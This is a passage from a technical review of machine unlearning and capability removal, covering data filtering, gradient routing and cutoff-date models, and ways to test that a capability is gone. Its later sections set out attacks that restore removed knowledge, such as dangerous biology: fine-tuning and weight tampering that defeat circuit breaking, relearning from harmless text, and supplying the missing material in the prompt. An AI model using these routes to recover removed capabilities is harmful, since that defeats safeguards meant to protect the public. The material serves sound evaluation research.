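A student that starts from random weights has no capability to remove, so the developer can try to keep the unwanted subject out of its training. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which the original training data is no longer available. A generator network produces images for which the student and teacher give different outputs, and the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

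Discarding every invented image that the teacher assigns to the unwanted class did little to remove the capability. On photographs of house numbers, students of one design still recognized 90.3% of the examples of the digit they were not supposed to learn, compared with 93.9% for the original network. As in the experiment that left out the 3s, the soft targets for other digits were enough to teach the missing one.

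A stricter filter from earlier work discards any image to which the teacher gives more than a 1% probability of being the unwanted digit, 7. This reduced the student's accuracy on 7s to zero, but its accuracy on the other digits fell to 55.2%. The generator produces images on which the student and teacher disagree, and a student that never learns about 7s disagrees with its teacher mostly about 7s. The generator therefore produces more and more of them, and the filter discards most of the generated images.

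Zhang and colleagues penalized the generator for producing the unwanted class. They also kept every image but edited the teacher's logits, lowering the unwanted class's logit to the smallest in the list and dividing the difference among the other classes. Suppose the student should not learn 3s, and the logits for a picture are 5 for "2", 2 for "3" and 0 for "7". The logit for "3" drops to 0 and the other two gain 1 each, giving 6, 0 and 1. The probability of a 3 falls from 4.7% to 0.2%, while the ratio of the probabilities of "2" and "7" stays the same.

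With both changes, accuracy was 0% on the unwanted digit and 92.7% on the others, compared with 94.1% for a network retrained without the digit. Relearning the digit took 96% as long as it did for the retrained network. Students with a different design, ResNet-18, did less well, relearning a missing digit in 45% of the retrained network's time and a missing class of everyday photographs in 28%. Starting from random weights and scoring 0% on a class therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned nothing useful for recognizing it. Presumably the teacher's remaining probabilities taught these students features that help recognize the missing class.

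### Filtering the pretraining text

Filtering the data before pretraining requires no teacher. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the best evidence that this works for a realistic subject. Running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training, so nearly all of the compute goes to pretraining a new model.

Filtering whole documents also wastes text, since a long article may contain only one paragraph about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) instead label individual tokens. During training, they either leave the labeled tokens out of the loss or replace them with a placeholder. When the unwanted subject was medicine, this removed as much medical ability as document filtering did and harmed other abilities less.

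Filtering tokens had a greater effect on larger models. For the largest models, it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the compute used to learn medicine. This figure measures how poor the model is at medicine after training, not how easily it could relearn the subject. The labels used for filtering can be imperfect if the developer has enough compute for pretraining.

### Giving the subject its own weights

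Alex Cloud and colleagues, who later discovered subliminal learning, proposed gradient routing in 2024. The model trains on everything, including the unwanted subject, but the training program controls which weights each example can change:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

This is an ordinary training step with learning rate $\eta$, except for the mask $m(x)$, which has one number for each weight. For a Korean document, the mask could be 1 for a small reserved block of weights and 0 for the rest. After training, the developer deletes the block, which should remove most of the model's ability to use Korean.

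*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking, which was used to remove one language from a small bilingual model and knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it gave a better balance than data filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. A likely reason is that the reserved weights soon become good at predicting the subject, so even an unlabelled document about it mostly changes those weights. If a filter misses the same document, training on it changes weights throughout the network.

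The resulting model took seven times as many fine-tuning steps to recover the removed capability as one unlearned with RMU. As with filtering, the developer must decide what to remove before pretraining starts. But one training run produces two models, one with the block and one without, which is convenient for experiments.

### Ablated models as scientific controls

Yang's rediscovery test depends on removing a theorem's whole forget-closure, meaning everything that leads to the theorem, including paraphrases. Taken literally, the closure has no limit, because even the axioms lead to the theorem. Yang exempts a list of permitted axioms and tools, so the experimenter has to choose what to exempt, and that choice largely determines how hard the test is.

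Existing unlearning methods have trouble even with paraphrased questions. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same 170 claims from computer science papers, then unlearned one set and tested the other. With GradDiff on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, exact answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the unlearned set, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other.

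Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings, but one of their own results is an exception. When they unlearned medical claims from a Llama model using a different method that changed all its weights, scores on both sets fell, from 71.9% to 26.7% and from 56.5% to 15.4%. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so it would be poorly suited to scientific work.

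Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran an experiment close to Yang's. They used reinforcement learning to make each of three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, forget an algorithm, rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the models programming problems that needed the algorithm, with a time limit, and let them test and revise their code. They repeated this for 20 algorithms.

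Without hints, none of the models ever recovered 9 of the 20. These are some of the success rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Hierholzer (a route using every edge once) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

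The researchers say that unlearning doesn't guarantee removal, so they treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could truly reinvent. But the rates could also be too low. The training rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm, so a model might avoid the right idea when it gets close to it while reasoning. Something like this seems to have happened in the last row, where the model could solve nearly all of the problems before unlearning but usually failed afterwards, even when the prompt explained what to do.

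A model that had never learned the algorithm could not recall the answer and would have no trained habit of avoiding it.

### Models that stop at a date

One way to build a student that lacks a capability is to pretrain it only on old text. The model then lacks everything discovered later, and nobody has to list the lemmas and paraphrases to filter out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. It also mentions Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

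The cutoff date is hard to enforce because old books have modern introductions and catalogues contain wrong dates. Talkie still contains information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces its model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that the archive had dated by its first volume. The standard base version of GPT-1900 also includes some later data, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

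Stated knowledge cut-offs for ordinary models can also be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a stated cut-off may apply only to pretraining, while later training on user feedback adds newer information. Only a model's release date puts a firm limit on how recent its knowledge can be.

A model trained on old text must also learn to answer questions, but there are no chat transcripts from 1930 to train it on. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach their model, talkie. They then had one Claude model judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie on its conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this made talkie's behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

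Luo and colleagues were much stricter. Every answer in their training data uses only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". They then asked several models about historical events, and counted how often each gave correct information beyond what was in the question:

| Model and stage | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before post-training | 8.8% | 0.3% |
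| Talkie, after training with Claude | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), before post-training | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large set of period answers | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small set of period answers | 20.5% | 0.3% |

Training with Claude added little, if any, knowledge of later events. Talkie's score on these events rose from about three to about nine out of 1,025. Its score on earlier events rose sixfold over the same training, so it had probably become better at expressing what it already knew, including what had leaked into its pretraining. The test can't distinguish this from new knowledge gained during the training with Claude. It also covers only well-known events, while modern ideas and ways of reasoning would be a greater concern in an experiment on discovery.

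*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) filters modern conversations, keeping those that someone could have written with the knowledge available before 2000.

The bigger problem is that these models reason poorly. TypewriterLM's base model got 27.9% on a science test where guessing gives about 25%, and the programs talkie gets right are one-liners or small edits of examples in its prompt. A model like this would fail to discover relativity even if language models in general can make such discoveries.

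### A design for one algorithm

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can reinvent the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a test case Yang also suggests. KMP first works out how the beginning of a word repeats within the word, which lets it find that word in a long text without going back over letters it has already read. The algorithm is harmless, a program can check any attempt to reinvent it, and its vocabulary is distinctive enough to filter.

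The base model should start from random weights and have several billion parameters, because smaller students gained little from reasoning traces in Ren and colleagues' experiments. The researcher filters KMP out of the training data, along with its code, its table of repeats and closely related algorithms that use the same trick, but keeps ordinary programming and simple ways of searching text. A second, identical model gets the same training without the filter. If it can't solve the problem either, the ablated model's failure can't be attributed to the filtering.

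The ideal teacher would be a strong reasoning model that had never learned KMP, but nobody has one. Reinforcement learning without a teacher would avoid the risk of a teacher passing on KMP, but DeepSeek's comparison suggests the student would reason noticeably worse. So the researcher uses an ordinary reasoning model from an unrelated family and relies on the transfer set and the loss to keep the student from learning KMP.

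Training on reasoning then has two stages. The student first learns from the teacher's written traces for Countdown and similar number puzzles, so that it can produce sensible attempts. The second stage is on-policy distillation on mathematics problems that don't involve text or repeated patterns. The teacher therefore never generates text about programming and never scores an attempt to search a text. The distillation loss is reverse KL, estimated only from the tokens the student generates, because this transfers facts least readily.

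KMP could still get back in at several points:

| Where | How it could leak | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Code that implements KMP without naming it | Train a classifier on examples of the code, and check samples by hand |
| Vocabulary | On-policy scoring is simplest if the student uses the teacher's tokens, which may include one for "KMP" | Remove such tokens |
| Puzzle traces | The teacher mentions string matching as a comparison | Discard any trace that contains the filtered terms |
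| On-policy scores | The teacher favours steps that resemble KMP | Exclude problems about sequences and repetition |
| Feedback during the test | A modern model hints at the answer | Use only test results, or let the student check its own work |
| The question itself | A time limit shows that a fast method exists | Count this as a hint, and also try a version without it |

The last leak, which is easy to overlook, is through the prompt. In one prompt, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to invent a shortest-path algorithm with a given running time, even though the original inventor couldn't have known that this running time was possible. Their feedback was less likely to leak information because the unlearned model reviewed its own failed attempts. This feedback kept the models working for longer but didn't help them recover any more algorithms.

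If the ablated model solves the problem, the researcher must still search the training data for anything the filter missed. If it fails, Zhao and colleagues' graded hints are a good next step. A model that succeeds only with the step-by-step hint can write the program but did not come up with the idea for it.

Studying a single algorithm this way would be expensive. Removing twenty unrelated results from the same base model would spread the cost across twenty studies, and gradient routing could provide the twin without a second pretraining run. A researcher on a small budget could instead test an existing model on a result published after its release, if one of suitable difficulty exists.

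### How the methods compare

These figures come from different models and subjects, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Unlearn-and-Distill is included for reference.

| Method | Labelling needed | Compute | Resistance to relearning | Loss of other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent teacher | The forget set, plus a sample of other data | About 1/70 of retraining | Probably weak | Usually about a point, up to 7 |
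| Adjusted logits | The exact passages to forget | Short fine-tuning | Weaker than UNDO | Small at low strength, but writing suffers at high strength |
| Prompted teacher | A prompt and 100 to 200 questions | Very short fine-tuning | Probably weak, though it resists simple prompts | Almost none on MMLU, some on other questions |
| Filtered transfer set, random student | The class to leave out | A full distillation | 28% to 96% of a retrained network's relearning time | 1 to 9 points below retraining |
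| Document filtering | All of the pretraining text, by classifier | A new pretraining run | Strong, up to 10,000 steps | None visible |
| Token filtering | Every token, by classifier | A new pretraining run | Probably strong | Less than with document filtering |
| Selective gradient masking | Part of the text, with some errors tolerated | A new pretraining run | Seven times as many steps as RMU | Some |
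| Unlearn-and-Distill | Under 0.01% of the pretraining data | About the same as pretraining | Close to an oracle in small models | Small with a well-tuned teacher |

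## Testing whether the capability is gone

Researchers have judged several of these methods only by asking the finished model questions, which is the easiest test to pass. In harder tests, they change the model's weights, give it the missing material, or let it try to work the material out.

### Asking questions

A low score on questions about a subject shows only that the model doesn't answer them correctly by default. *DUET* also has the model continue passages, which makes an accidental pass less likely but still tests only default behaviour.

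A model could score well above chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology. Guessing should give 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. To prevent this, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

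A developer can also search for prompts that bring the knowledge out, but nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that such a search gives only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. They propose also tampering with the model's weights or activations.

They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, producing 65 versions, then attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version from each of four methods. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations on unwanted text. TAR trains the model against simulated tampering.

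| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also lowered the model's conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

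Tampering also helps evaluate models whose weights stay private. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat, on 60 models, a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, although the estimate was sometimes too low and all 65 models came from the same base model.

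### How near the capability is

A relearning test measures how much training it takes to bring a capability back, and the result depends heavily on how the tester trains the model. A learning rate that is too low barely changes the weights, and one that is too high damages the whole model, so Lee and colleagues try several rates and report the worst case.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that recovery often peaks partway through training and then falls, so a single measurement at the end can miss it. They recommend measuring at every step and reporting the maximum.

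The tester still has to compare the worst-case result with that of an oracle, a model retrained without the data. For example, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than three older methods, but not as well as the oracle. Without that last comparison, the removal would have looked more complete than it was. Studies of modern language models usually have no oracle and rely on substitutes, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

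The robustness score that Lee and colleagues used for UNDO includes this comparison, but it can be misleading. If, after the same attack, a model with unlearning alone answers 80% of questions correctly, a model trained on filtered data answers 20%, and the model under test answers 35%, the score is (35 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.75.

The score applies only to that attack. If a longer attack brought the three models to 85%, 60% and 80%, the score would fall to (80 − 85)/(60 − 85), or 0.2. A useless defence can also get a high score. Results of 80%, 76% and 77% give 0.75 as well, even though all three models have learned the subject. It's therefore best to report the three accuracies along with the score.

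Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability has been removed, because some defences work by making the model hard to fine-tune. The knowledge may still be there, and an attacker who finds better training settings may recover it quickly.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning a model on the removed subject can teach it that subject again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

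Their standard for removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with weights that were no different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, if *Y* is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the two should share no information:

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

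Nobody can compute exactly how much of the removed information remains in a real model's weights, so researchers estimate it. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model answers the held-out questions correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights.

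In the main experiments, the researchers tried to remove knowledge from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters using GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by at most 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

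That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed among four options would count as recovering 36% of that score. A recovery of 88% would then be about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two checks support the method. In the first, researchers retrained a model on part of a set of randomly generated birthdays that it had never seen. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so the retraining itself taught it little about them. In the second, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. Suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

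The result was different for birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. After ordinary unlearning with GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the test recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make methods look more robust than they are on knowledge from pretraining. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one such dataset.

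A model can pass this test and still contain the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, restoring some might not restore the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training a model on one part of a skill usually teaches it some of the rest.

### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may be able to restore a removed capability without training the model on any of the removed facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used unlearning to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on general information based on public articles. They checked that this text didn't directly answer any test question. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after the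 fine-tuning. In another version, where unlearning had changed all the weights, fine-tuning raised the average from 1.27 to 6.2.

Some of this rise may only reflect better writing. The ratings measured how good and relevant the answers were, and the unlearned model often wrote fragments, so training on almost any clear text could have raised them. Results also depended on the type of question. After RMU, training on harmless text restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences.

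Hu and colleagues found clearer evidence in a smaller experiment. They had a model memorize lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, stopping at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model produced "Mark" again in 100% of tests. With three appearances it did so in 23%, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the association between them.

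Yoon and colleagues found that sentence structure mattered more than topic in determining which text best restored unlearned knowledge. They made a model unlearn the names of invented authors, then retrained it in two ways. Retraining on questions about other authors, in the same form as the test questions, brought the names back after a few steps. Retraining on differently worded questions about the original authors sometimes never did, even though those questions contained the names. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names much harder to recover. The model had learned these invented facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for knowledge from pretraining.

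If a model never learned a subject, training it on unrelated text should not make it better at that subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on dangerous biology didn't change, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking.

Some newer tests examine a model's internals instead of retraining it. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) replace some of a model's activations with another model's to find which layers hold a fact and to score how much of it unlearning erased. This score was the most reliable of 20 measures compared on 150 unlearned models. It requires a model without the fact as a baseline, so it doesn't remove the need for an oracle.

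### Putting the missing material in the prompt

Even an oracle can use knowledge it never learned if someone supplies it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has perfectly forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, stripes and size, because it needs them to recognize other animals. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can then reason about tigers. The paper argues, without reporting experiments, that no unlearning method can prevent this, since the same explanation would work on a model that had never seen the word.

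O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a Claude model write a question about each one that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence they tried.

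How much this matters depends on who has the material. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds only its help in using it. If the model stays on its owner's computers, the weakness can even be useful, because the owner can give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Working it out from what remains

A model may also deduce the removed material from facts it still has. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the removed fact still follows from facts the model kept, and "deep" if it doesn't. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) used language models to judge what could be inferred from the remaining knowledge, and found that ordinary evaluations overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

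Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this with relationships between Harry Potter characters. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both. The researchers chose 100 such facts and searched each model for chains of other facts that lead to them. They then unlearned the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, or the targets with a small selection that broke every chain. These are the results for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, using one of their five unlearning methods:

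| Facts unlearned | How thoroughly the chains were broken (0 to 1) | Unchanged answers about nearby facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Targets and a small selection | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Blocking nearly every deduction destroyed most of the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject. The selective method did much less damage but left many chains usable. It also became less effective as the number of target facts grew. With another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. A whole field of biology contains far more than 200 facts.

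The score measures whether the model still has the facts needed for a deduction, not whether it makes the deduction, which depends on how well it reasons.

A student that reasons well but lacks facts is therefore especially vulnerable to having the capability restored, because greater reliability at each step makes a long deduction far more likely to succeed. Tang and Yang's students gained this kind of skill without learning most of the new tables. If the prompt had included those tables, the students would probably have had most of what they needed.

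Good reasoning probably also helps a model use the material it is given, which the small models in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments did poorly. Nobody seems to have tested the same ablated model before and after teaching it to reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Reasoning can't supply arbitrary facts the way a prompt can, so deduction matters most in subjects such as chemistry, where much follows from general principles. A fair test in such a subject lets the model write long reasoning traces and make many attempts, and lets an oracle do the same. If both find the answer, the removal may have worked perfectly without preventing the harm.

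### What a developer can claim

Each test supports a fairly narrow claim:

| Test passed | Reasonable claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in several formats | The model doesn't show the capability by default | Unusual prompts or a little fine-tuning may bring it out |
| Prompt attacks | These attacks don't work | Someone may find a better one |
| Relearning, without an oracle | An attacker with this much data and training doesn't recover the capability | A longer or better-tuned attack may work |
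| Relearning, compared with an oracle | The model has no measurable head start over one that never learned the subject, under these attacks | Enough training can teach the subject to either model |
| Retraining on other removed facts | The held-out facts don't return along with the others | The facts may be hidden separately, and skills remain untested |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | The kinds of ordinary customization tested don't restore the capability | Deliberate attacks may |
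| Missing material in the prompt | The model doesn't make use of this material when someone supplies it | Fine-tuning may restore its ability to do so |
| Long reasoning without the material | The model didn't work out the answer in this many attempts | Hints, tools or more attempts may be enough |
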